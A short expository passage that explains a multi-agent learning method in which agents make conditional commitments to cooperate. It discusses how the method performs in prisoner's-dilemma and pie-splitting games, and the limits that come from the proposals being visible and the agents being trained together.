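Each agent has to learn what to propose, when to commit, and what to do if there is no commitment. When an agent adjusts its proposals, it also considers how they affect the other agents' willingness to commit. It can use the other agents' actual decision rules or estimate those rules from their behavior.

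Conditional commitments of this kind make mutual cooperation an equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma. Zhu and colleagues report that their method outperformed several alternatives in various games where individual and shared interests conflict. In one alternative, the agents learned independently, and in another they could sign contracts to transfer rewards to each other.

In this experiment, agents see each other's proposals before they are bound, so it does not measure unseen commitments. If two agents dividing a pie each proposed to take 60 units, at least one could decline after seeing the overlap. They would then have to play the demand game without a commitment, and the protocol does not determine which of them should ask for less. An earlier method by Hughes and colleagues (2020), which Zhu and colleagues describe, also prevents incompatible commitments, because it binds agents only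 if they propose the same plan for everyone.

The agents also had an easier task than strangers, because they learned by playing with one another. They were more like the Jena students in the last round, who had learned what to expect from other players, than like two agents who have never met and commit only once.
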